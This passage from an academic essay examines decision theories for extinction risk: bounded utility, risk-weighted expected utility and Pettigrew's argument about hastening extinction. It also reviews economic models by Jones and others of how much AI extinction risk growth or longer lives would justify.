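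The defender can answer that we have no reliable intuitions about 10⁸⁰ years. She can also choose a larger K, so that such refusals happen only at scales far beyond what we can imagine. But a larger K makes the planner more willing to risk extinction. The planner refuses the standing gamble only if K is below 14.4 billion, and the value of a trillion good lives is then already within 10⁻³⁰ of the ceiling, so any number of further lives would add less than that.

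### Distant and past lives

With a ceiling, the value of a new life depends on how many other good lives there are. About 100 billion people have already lived. If all their lives were good and K is ten billion, the world already scores 0.99995, and the next good life adds less than 0.005% of the value that the first one added.

On this curve, past lives don't affect choices between prospects that contain only good lives, because they reduce every difference in score by the same proportion. The same is true of distant lives, even if their number is uncertain, provided that number is independent of the planner's options. Other curves with a ceiling lack this property, and this curve loses it once bad lives are involved.

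Suppose distant galaxies contain a trillion bad lives, and the planner applies the curve to the total number of good lives minus bad ones, with K at ten billion. Adding ten billion good lives leaves the world at almost exactly −1. The standing gamble has a 60% chance of bringing the total to zero and otherwise leaves the world near −1, so its expected utility is −0.4. She now accepts the gamble she refused when those galaxies were empty, even though she cannot help anyone who lives there.

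This violates separability. Beckstead and Thomas show how severe the violation can be, using an example in which a galaxy's population is linked to the options. The numbers below follow their design, with K set to ten billion.

| Good lives | 50% chance | 10⁻¹³ chance | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy, whatever the planner does | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 0 |
| Added by the likely bet | 3 × 10²³ | 0 | 0 |
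| Added by the unlikely bet | 0 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0 |

The likely bet succeeds only when the galaxy already has enough people to bring utility close to its ceiling, so it adds just 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ to expected utility. The planner therefore prefers the unlikely bet, which adds 10⁻¹³, even though the likely bet is five trillion times as likely to succeed and would create a trillion times as many people.

Defenders can point out that separability has problems of its own. As Russell showed, the unrestricted principle conflicts with stochastic dominance in St Petersburg cases, so almost everyone has to restrict it or give it up. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson tries to save as much of it as possible. He argues that restricting it to lotteries with finitely many outcomes would make it too weak, because a choice made today could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg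 game. He instead proposes that unaffected events should be irrelevant whenever they are probabilistically independent of the options.

Wilkinson's version avoids Russell's contradiction, which relies on lotteries whose results are linked. It also doesn't apply to the table above, where the galaxy's population is linked to the bets. But together with stochastic dominance, it still implies recklessness and almost every verdict of expected value theory. Defenders of a ceiling can therefore reply that anyone who thinks even moderate risk aversion is reasonable already has grounds to reject the principle.

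There is also a case for letting distant lives affect the value of ours, since human extinction seems worse if we are the only intelligent beings in the universe than if millions of other civilisations are flourishing. On MacAskill's theory, distant lives reduce the value of ours only if there are a great many of them and their experiences are very similar to ours. He therefore considers its violation of separability milder than those of rival views. These points make a limited dependence on distant lives easier to accept, but they give little reason to choose the unlikely bet in the table.

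### Long shots near the ceiling

Timidity doesn't eliminate bets on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life has always been wonderful, but can't rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid a terrible past. A planner can choose either a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the official history is true, or one that gives a similar benefit to only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true.

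Suppose the world is worth as much as a trillion good lives if the official history is true and zero if the conspiracy theory is true, and K is ten billion. The benefit to everyone is worth as much as a billion good lives, and the benefit to the few is worth as much as 1,000. If the conspiracy theory has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, helping the few adds 10⁻¹⁹ to expected utility. Helping everyone adds less than 10⁻⁴⁴, because the world is already so close to the ceiling if the official history is true. The planner should therefore bet on the conspiracy theory and help the few.

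A defender might compare this to insurance, which pays out in the unlikely situations where people need money most. She can add that a ceiling and a floor on utility limit the value of any unlikely outcome. With scores between −1 and 1, changing the outcome of a one-in-a-trillion case can add at most two trillionths to expected utility, whereas a reckless planner has no such limit. But the insurance comparison works only if people who are already well off gain little from having more. In the utopia, everyone alive would gain as much from the benefit as they would if the past had been terrible.

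## Giving worse outcomes extra weight

A planner can value every good life equally and still be cautious about gambling with lives. A ceiling on utility produces caution by making extra lives worth less. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility produces it by changing how much the probabilities of outcomes count, without changing the value of lives.

The planner first orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best. She starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is certain to do at least that well. She then adds the improvement from each outcome to the next, multiplied by r(p), where p is her chance of doing at least as well as the better of the two. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, the score is

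u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

The risk function r rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If r(p) = p, the score is ordinary expected utility. A function such as p² is less than p between 0 and 1, so each possible improvement gets less weight than its probability, and worse outcomes get extra weight.

In the running example, misery is worth −1 trillion, extinction 0 and flourishing 1 trillion. The gamble has a 90% chance of avoiding misery and a 60% chance of flourishing, so its score is −1 + r(0.9) + r(0.6) trillion.

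| Risk function | Weight on misery | Weight on extinction | Weight on flourishing | Score (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.50 |
| p² | 19% | 45% | 36% | 0.17 |
| p³ | 27% | 51% | 22% | −0.055 |

The sure ten billion lives score 0.01 under every risk function because they involve no risk. The planner therefore accepts the gamble under p² but refuses it under p³, where she would prefer even certain extinction, which scores 0, to the gamble.

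In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) reports Buchak's rough limit on how cautious a reasonable person can be, which is to give the worse half of outcomes five times as much weight as the better half. The function p² makes the ratio three and p³ makes it seven. With about p^2.58, which matches Buchak's limit, the gamble scores 0.029 and the planner still narrowly accepts it. But if the bad lives were twice as bad, she would refuse the gamble even with p².

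### Ceilings, suffering and risk

Risk weighting, a ceiling on utility and a heavier weight on suffering can all lead a planner to refuse the standing gamble, but they lead to different decisions in simpler cases. In the table, the risk function is p², the ceiling uses K = ten billion, and the last column multiplies suffering by ten.

| Choice | Risk weighting | Ceiling | Weight on suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
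| 10 good lives, or an even chance of 30 or none | 10 lives | Gamble | Gamble |
| 10 billion good lives, or an even chance of 30 billion or none | 10 billion lives | 10 billion lives | Gamble |
| Nobody, or 5 good lives and 1 bad one for certain | 6 lives | 6 lives | Nobody |

Of the three approaches, only a ceiling prevents recklessness. It hardly affects small gambles, whereas risk weighting makes a planner equally cautious whether ten lives or ten billion are at stake. Extra weight on suffering matters only when some lives are bad, but then it matters even if nothing is uncertain.

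### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that people's lives in it go well. They usually argue that this work has the highest expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew keeps their values but replaces expected utility with Buchak's rule. His argument has four premises:

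1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given some inputs from the chooser and others from morality.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. The chooser should use her own probabilities, if they are reasonable, and utilities that measure moral value. In one version of the argument, she also uses her own risk function. In a stronger version, she combines the attitudes of everyone her choice might affect and gives the risk averse extra weight.
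4. With a moderately risk-averse function, making extinction slightly more likely scores higher than doing nothing, which scores higher than making it slightly less likely.

The first version implies that risk-averse people should support a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity, and the second implies that everyone should.

Premise 4 relies on the fact that preventing extinction makes every future in which humanity survives more likely, including a miserable one. Pettigrew illustrates this with four futures, measuring utility in years of extremely happy human life. The long futures contain ten billion people for a billion years.

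| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can raise or lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. Pettigrew uses the function p^1.5 and others that curve more sharply. With p^1.5, a birdwatcher who values each new species equally would rate an even chance of seeing 100 species or none about as good as seeing 35 for certain.

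The effect of lowering the chance of extinction breaks down as follows, in millions of units.

| Source of the change | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| At least a middling future more likely | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Long miserable future more likely | −10 | −15 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

Raising the chance of extinction has the opposite effect, so it gains 8.9 million units under the risk-weighted rule. Misery's weight is only 1.5 times its probability. The weight on the best outcome changes more, because p^1.5 turns a one-in-100,000 chance into a weight of about one in 32 million.

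Pettigrew finds that his result holds for any initial probability of extinction and for larger or smaller changes in it. The result depends much more on the probability of a long happy future. Suppose a long miserable future is always 100 times less likely than a long happy one. With p^1.5, preventing extinction scores higher once the probability of the happy future exceeds about one in 10,000. With p², the threshold is about one in 100. A longtermist who thinks humanity has a fair chance of flourishing can therefore be quite risk averse and still want to prevent extinction.

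The result also depends on the values assigned to the futures. Art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. If they tripled the happy future's value, preventing extinction would be the better choice with p^1.5. But Pettigrew finds that with p^1.6 it would be the worse choice even if they multiplied that value by eight. He expects counting animals and artificial minds to make little difference, because they could suffer in the miserable future as well as thrive in the happy one.

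Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. He expects many readers to conclude that longtermists have the wrong values or that consequentialism is false, and he is agnostic about which lesson to draw. In an earlier version, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), he said he had found no flaw in the argument but hoped there was one.

### Whether the rule is rational

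The usual support for premise 2 comes from choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

No utility function for money fits both preferences. If getting nothing is worth 0, the first preference requires an 11% chance of $1 million to be worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million, and the second requires the reverse. Risk weighting can fit both. With p² as the weighting and utility equal to the square root of the money in millions, the certain million scores 1 and the lottery 0.99, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.022 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012. Defenders of expected utility can reply that people also care about regret, so getting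 nothing is a worse outcome if they turned down a certain million.

The rule violates independence, because a risk that all the planner's options share can change her choice. If her risk function is p^2.5, which is within Buchak's limit, the standing gamble scores 0.047, so she accepts it. Adding the earlier asteroid, which has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity whatever she does, lowers the gamble's score to −0.029 and the sure option's to 0.006, so she refuses the gamble.

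The asteroid cuts the probabilities of misery and flourishing by a fifth each. But it adds probability to extinction, which ranks between them, so the weight on flourishing falls by 43% and the weight on misery by only 19%. It is hard to see why an asteroid she can't affect should make the gamble less attractive.

This can make her plans inconsistent over time. Suppose she will choose only after the asteroid has missed. Beforehand, she wants to take the sure option if the asteroid misses. Once it has missed, she faces the original choice and takes the gamble. This leaves her open to the same exploitation as a planner who ignores small probabilities.

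Pettigrew considers a different problem about time. His birdwatcher faces two choices, each between seeing 49 new species for certain and an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The risky trips are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If she judges each choice separately, she chooses the safe trip both times and sees 98 species, but taking both risky trips would have guaranteed 100.

He answers that if she knows both choices are coming, she will compare the whole sequences and take both risky trips. If she doesn't know, her loss is no more troubling than those an expected-utility maximiser can suffer when new evidence changes her probabilities. This is a good answer for the birdwatcher, but looking ahead doesn't help the planner with the asteroid, who already knows she will abandon the plan she prefers.

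### Deferring to other people's caution

The stronger version of Pettigrew's argument must explain why someone who isn't risk averse should choose as if she were. He describes eight hikers roped together below a dangerous summit. They agree on the odds and how good or bad each outcome would be, but three are too risk averse to continue. The leader cannot consult the others, and if she falls, everyone will be badly hurt. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back even though the majority would go on.

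Buchak proposed a stricter principle for choosing on another person's behalf. We should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Mogensen recounts Buchak's example of an acquaintance whose injury may be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would leave some pain either way. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

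Pettigrew finds this principle too strong, because a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance is very cautious would be enough to determine the choice. He would give extra weight to the more cautious attitudes without ignoring the others, and only when someone might be harmed. For a group, he suggests a weighted average of the members' risk functions.

In Pettigrew's own model, that average supports his conclusion only if it excludes almost everyone who isn't risk averse. Suppose risk-neutral people, with r(p) = p, have 1% of the weight and everyone else has r(p) = p^1.5. Preventing extinction then scores higher than doing nothing, because 1% of a gain of about a billion units outweighs 99% of a loss of 8.9 million. Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk averse, but a majority is not enough for this method to support his conclusion.

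Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the leader should defer to the hikers' attitudes at all. They think a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent explains the case more naturally. It would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing how risk averse the patient is. They claim only that such a duty fits common intuitions better, not that it exists.

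They also ask whether people's preferences about risk reflect what is best for them, and test this with a two-person version of Allais's choices.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Ann small benefit, Bob large | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |
| Second policy | Ann large benefit, Bob small | Ann nothing, Bob small | Ann small, Bob nothing |

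If Ann and Bob both have Allais's preferences, both prefer the first policy. Yet the policies offer the same chances of the same patterns of benefits and differ only in who gets what, so it seems an impartial planner should be indifferent between them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that such preferences probably don't express people's best interests, which removes one reason for the planner to defer to those preferences.

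Mogensen uses a similar case to show that a planner who follows everyone's risk-weighted prospects must care about something besides how good the outcomes are. Respecting people's attitudes to risk therefore fits better with a morality based on what we can justify to each person than with the consequentialism Pettigrew is testing.

Pettigrew's own method can go against everyone's preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the risk function p². They can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The coin toss is worth only 2.75 to each, so both prefer the certain 5. But total welfare is certain to be 11 with the coin toss and 10 without it, so a planner who applies their risk function to the total chooses the coin toss.

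In reply to a similar objection, Pettigrew says that any plausible rule for maximising total welfare can have this result, and he attributes it to differences in people's attitudes to risk. But in Mogensen's case, Ann and Bob have the same attitude. Mogensen argues that a planner who overrides both of them cannot justify her choice by appealing to respect for their attitudes, though he doesn't claim that tossing the coin is wrong.

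### Risk attitudes of people who may never exist

The conflict is harder to avoid when the choice affects who will live. Mogensen, like some others, rejects comparisons between existing and never existing, so he thinks Bob's prospect has no defined value if Bob exists in only some outcomes. The planner could consider only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for risk attitudes would have little bearing on the long-run future. She could also treat never existing as a welfare of zero, which Mogensen does not find credible.

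Another option is to work out how good each person's prospect is, given that a particular population exists, and then apply the risk function again across populations. Mogensen shows a problem with this using an example he credits to Tim L. Williamson, in which three states are equally likely and everyone's risk function is p².

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 10 | 0 |
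| Bob | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | Never exists |

Each state has a different population, so the planner uses their totals of 4, 10 and 10, and the prospect scores 6.7. Now suppose Carl is added to state 3 with a welfare of 1. States 2 and 3 then contain the same three people, so she combines those two states for each person before adding up their values. Ann's and Bob's even chances of 10 are worth 2.5 each and Carl's even chance of 1 is worth 0.25, which makes a total of 5.25. The prospect's score drops to 4.6, although the only change is an extra life worth living.

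Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add a version of the non-identity problem, Parfit's puzzle about choices that determine who will exist. A parent can have a child in her twenties, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up risk averse. Or she can wait and have a different child, who will certainly be fairly satisfied and will grow up to seek risks. The first child's attitude to risk favours waiting and the second's favours the gamble, so whichever she chooses, she should have done otherwise.

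One remedy is to judge each option by the attitudes people would have if the parent chose it, but this can favor an option that is worse however things turn out. Suppose she is choosing between a city and a suburb before having a child. In either place the child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and both lives would be slightly better in the suburb. She would have a risk-averse child in the suburb and a different, risk-seeking child in the city. Since the gamble looks better to someone who seeks risks, the remedy implies that she should move to the city.

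Pettigrew suggests that a planner should at least refuse a gamble if every population she might bring about would, on balance, want her to refuse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition is unlikely to hold.

### Other ways to prevent misery

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even a very risk-averse planner need not hasten extinction. She could instead work against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Whatever her attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it raises the chance of middling and happy futures than if it raises the chance of extinction.

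Pettigrew's model supports them on this point. In the model, hastening extinction lowers the chance of a long miserable future by only about one in a trillion. With p^1.5 as the weighting function, a donation that moved the same amount of probability from misery to a middling future would gain about 15 million units, compared with 8.9 million from hastening extinction.

They also doubt that humanity could end peacefully. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and other routes would involve wars or disasters that could make lasting misery more likely. Pettigrew's model assumes a charity that avoids this problem. They leave open whether earlier extinction would be better than later extinction if those were the only options.

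Their last example separates a concern about risk from a concern about suffering. Civilisations on two planets share a fate, with a 70% chance of utopia (worth 100 on each planet) and a 30% chance of dystopia (worth −100), while an empty planet is worth 0. With p², letting civilisation continue on one planet scores −2, so the planner prefers extinction. Humanity can die out now, or it can wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too.

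Dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting adds a 50% chance of the middle outcome, two empty planets, which cuts the weight on utopia from 49% to 12%, but cuts the weight on dystopia only from 51% to 28%. The planner therefore refuses to wait, even though waiting might let her prevent a gamble she considers unacceptable. If she multiplied suffering by ten instead of weighting risks, she would wait, because a 50% chance of preventing the second civilisation would halve its expected harm.

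## How much extinction risk would greater wealth justify?

Economists who study AI and extinction usually start from how much richer people would become, not from how many people will ever live. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk a planner should accept from an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year. He uses ordinary expected utility, without Buchak's extra weight on worse outcomes, so any caution comes from how utility rises with consumption.

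### The price of a year of life

American policymakers typically value preventing a death at about $10 million. This figure applies to small risks. For example, avoiding a one-in-10,000 chance of death is worth $1,000. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 for each remaining year. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 per person per year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times average annual consumption.

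In symbols, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is the utility of living for a year at consumption c, with death assigned a utility of zero, and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) gives the value of a year of life in dollars, and dividing that by c expresses it in years of consumption. If every dollar added the same utility, v would be 1. It is higher because the first few thousand dollars keep a person alive, while the last few thousand buy much less important things.

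Jones uses CRRA utility (constant relative risk aversion), a standard curve in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ = 1, the case called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much. When γ is above 1, utility cannot exceed the ceiling ū.

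If we set today's average consumption to 1, the American figure requires v(1) = 6, so ū is 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

Jones's substantive assumption is the size of the gap in utility between death and life today, which he infers from what people pay to avoid small risks. Setting death at zero is harmless in itself. If a life were worth $20 million instead of $10 million, the risks he finds acceptable for γ = 2 would fall by almost half. He also treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone alive, and leaves out futures that are worse than extinction.

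### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, the planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Consumption grows at a rate g while it runs, and humanity faces an extinction risk of δ a year. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. The planner therefore maximises

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

Running the AI slightly longer adds utility at the rate g × u′(c)c, but loses it at the rate δ × u(c). She should stop when the two are equal, which means

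v(c) = g/δ.

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the decision-maker runs the AI until v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10. Under log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c must reach 4, which requires consumption to grow 55-fold and takes 40 years. At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

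| γ | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of running it | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts using AI, whichever of the three utility curves she uses. At 1%, under log utility, she uses it for 40 years. Jones says he made up both figures, and nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

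The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. At γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times her consumption, while someone with twice the average values it at 13 times hers. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the first person wants to run the AI and the second doesn't.

The one-in-three risk also depends on the assumption that growth stops when the AI does. Suppose instead that ordinary growth of 2% a year continues without AI, that risks and gains arrive over time, and that the planner discounts the future at ρ = 2% a year. If g₀ is ordinary growth, a log planner then stops when

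v(c) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ = 8 − 1 = 7.

She runs the AI for ten years instead of 40, at a total risk of about 10%. At γ = 2 she never turns it on.

### Adopting AI once and for all

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth and a single decision. The planner either never uses the AI or adopts it permanently, in which case everyone dies immediately with probability δ. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Future utility also loses 1% of its weight each year, after allowing for births. The planner should adopt the AI if δ is below

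δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI if humanity survives).

This is the earlier break-even rule. For γ = 2 and 10% growth, the planner gets 95.1% of the value of flourishing without AI, so she should accept at most a 4.9% risk of disaster. If the disaster were as bad as flourishing is good, the limit would be half that.

The table gives the highest acceptable risk in the working paper.

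| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ = 2, infinite wealth adds little because today's utility is 6 and the maximum is 7. If consumption would otherwise never grow, an immediate jump to the maximum would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14.3%. But ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, after discounting, which reduces the justifiable risk to 7.1%.

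If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and any chance of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this recklessness about wealth unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. But most evidence about γ comes from choices at ordinary levels of consumption, from which we can't infer much about how people would value a thousandfold increase.

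### Longer lives

Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk at γ = 3 from 1.9% to 26.5%, far more than infinite wealth does, because ū limits how good a year of life can be but not how many years people can live. In the model, lower mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Deaths and discounting together then reduce the weight on future utility by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, so the future counts for as much as 66.7 undiscounted years instead of 50. A 25% risk of extinction exactly cancels that gain, and extra consumption justifies the rest of the acceptable risk.

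These figures compare AI with a world where mortality never improves. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality after 50 years anyway, the future without AI would count for about 56 years, and longer lives would justify a risk of only 16%. The acceptable risk would fall further if safer, more specialised AI could produce the same cures.

### Discounting and births

Giving the future more weight raises the acceptable extinction risk if AI lengthens lives, but lowers it if AI leaves mortality unchanged. Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%. If AI brings infinite consumption but no change in mortality, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3, because there is more future to lose and ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. As the total discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk.

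If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90% for both values of γ. The total discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, so a constant, permanent flow of utility is worth 2,000 times its annual value instead of 182 times.

Much of this effect comes from new people. Jones holds the birth rate per person constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster for ever. He argues that this isn't important, and offers an example where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and an undiscounted sum of utility then justifies a risk of up to 50%. That is still enormous but far below 90%, so the justified risk depends a good deal on the assumption about births.

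Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the deaths of 10% of people. The constant birth rate also supports this, because it means the population never recovers from those deaths. Jones accepts that people may not see the two risks as equivalent, and that distinguishing them could lower the acceptable risk.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a related distinction between how individuals and society discount future utility. For an individual, the risk of her own death and the risk of human extinction both reduce the weight of future utility. For society, births can replace people who die of causes such as cancer, but not a generation lost to extinction. If births balance ordinary deaths, only the extinction risk reduces that weight.

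Jones revised his model before publishing it as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He summarised the published findings in slides for a July 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). For 10% growth with γ at 2 or 3, he put the acceptable risk at 2% or less, so by his later figures the working paper's 4.9% is too high. Under log utility, he still put it at one in three. With mortality halved and γ at 3, he put it at 25%, and said that a large risk remains acceptable even if the social discount rate falls to zero.

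The revised figure is more plausible than 90%. A planner who gave every generation full weight, but let people discount the later years of their own lives by 1% a year, would accept an extinction risk of up to about 25% to halve mortality. This is because halving mortality would make each lifetime a third more valuable, however many generations she counted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since built a model around the life expectancy of people now alive.

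### Existing dangers, delay and unequal gains

Refusing AI is perfectly safe in Jones's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if dangerous technologies already exist, stagnation is also risky. Faster progress can reduce total risk by bringing safety technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to want to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

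A small existing danger can change Jones's answer considerably. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes, and AI would eliminate that risk. At γ = 2 with 10% growth, the acceptable one-time risk rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. But AI could add to existing dangers, for example by helping people design pathogens, which would lower the acceptable risk.

The planner may also be able to wait. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a one-time risk of 2%, a year's delay is worthwhile if safety research during that year lowers the risk to about 1.84% or less. If AI would also halve mortality, some people it could have saved would die during the delay, so the risk would have to fall to about 1.4%. Jones suggests it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further and then apply his calculation.

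He also assumes that everyone consumes the same amount, so everyone shares the gains. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), AI owners can capture the gains instead. If the economy grew tenfold but households' share of it fell by more than 90%, households would be poorer than before. Even with no extinction risk, they could reasonably veto AI if they had no way to secure compensation from its owners, who might have gained enough to pay it.

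Competing developers may also accept more risk than a planner would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares two competing developers with a planner who counts the losses of both. Suppose deployment has a 10% chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 100, and investment costs are negligible. The planner would deploy only if success brought a prize of about 22 or more. A developer that counted only its own loss would deploy for about 11, even if it did not fear that its rival would deploy first.

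### A much stricter estimate

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious results with the same kind of utility curve. In the April 2026 version, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3%. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 45% with log utility, 0.28% with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ = 2. They prefer γ = 1.5 as a realistic value and conclude that a planner would probably refuse AI unless it was almost completely safe.

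The main reason for the gap is how they value life. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level rather than matching their curve to the American figure of six years of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. People's ordinary decisions about safety do not suggest values that high.

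If we keep their growth and discount rates but set the value of a year of life to six years of consumption, the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Their near-zero tolerance for extinction risk is therefore weak evidence that standard economics rules out risky AI.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge a problem that also affects Jones's model. With CRRA utility, one parameter describes both how people prefer to spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, but a person's saving habits may be poor evidence of how much extinction risk is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner add that a few leaders with an unusual tolerance for risk may make the actual decision, and that competition may push them to accept even more risk.

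They also ask how much consumption a planner would give up to remove the risk if AI were coming anyway. With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, she would permanently give up 87.5% of annual consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less severe than it sounds because, although consumption would fall to an eighth, 30% growth would return it to its original level in about seven years.

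### How much to spend on safety

The paper behind Jones's 2025 talk puts a high value on reducing AI risk without assuming explosive growth or counting future generations. It starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

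How much people should spend depends on how far the money would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline case, they spend a share of GDP every year for ten years and then face a single extinction risk, which is 1% if they spend nothing. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a total equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

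Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar saves less than a dollar's worth of life. On Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the baseline case saves about three dollars' worth. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the first dollar would save about 60 cents' worth, and the right amount to spend would be zero. The right amount would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

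Jones calculated the best share of GDP to spend each year on reducing extinction risk under ten million combinations of assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the part that spending could avoid ranged from none to all of it, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was zero in about a third of the combinations and at least 1% in 65% of them.

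The 8.1% is an average of the separate answers for each combination, not a recommended budget. A planner who doesn't know which combination is true has to choose one budget for all of them, and the best choice may differ from that average. Jones also had to guess how effective spending would be, and he ends his slides by asking what evidence there is. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

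Safety spending also affects whether the planner should adopt AI. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, she would refuse a 6% risk under the working paper's model. If spending could cut the risk to 3%, she would accept, provided the spending reduced the total welfare she could expect from adopting AI at that lower risk by less than about 2%.

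## Risking extinction to lengthen existing lives

In Jones's model, halving mortality justified far more extinction risk than unlimited wealth did. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses on longer lives. It examines when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and without such a cure most people now alive will die within decades. Bostrom therefore thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

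The paper takes a person-affecting view, so it counts only people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, though it may be part of a more plausible view.

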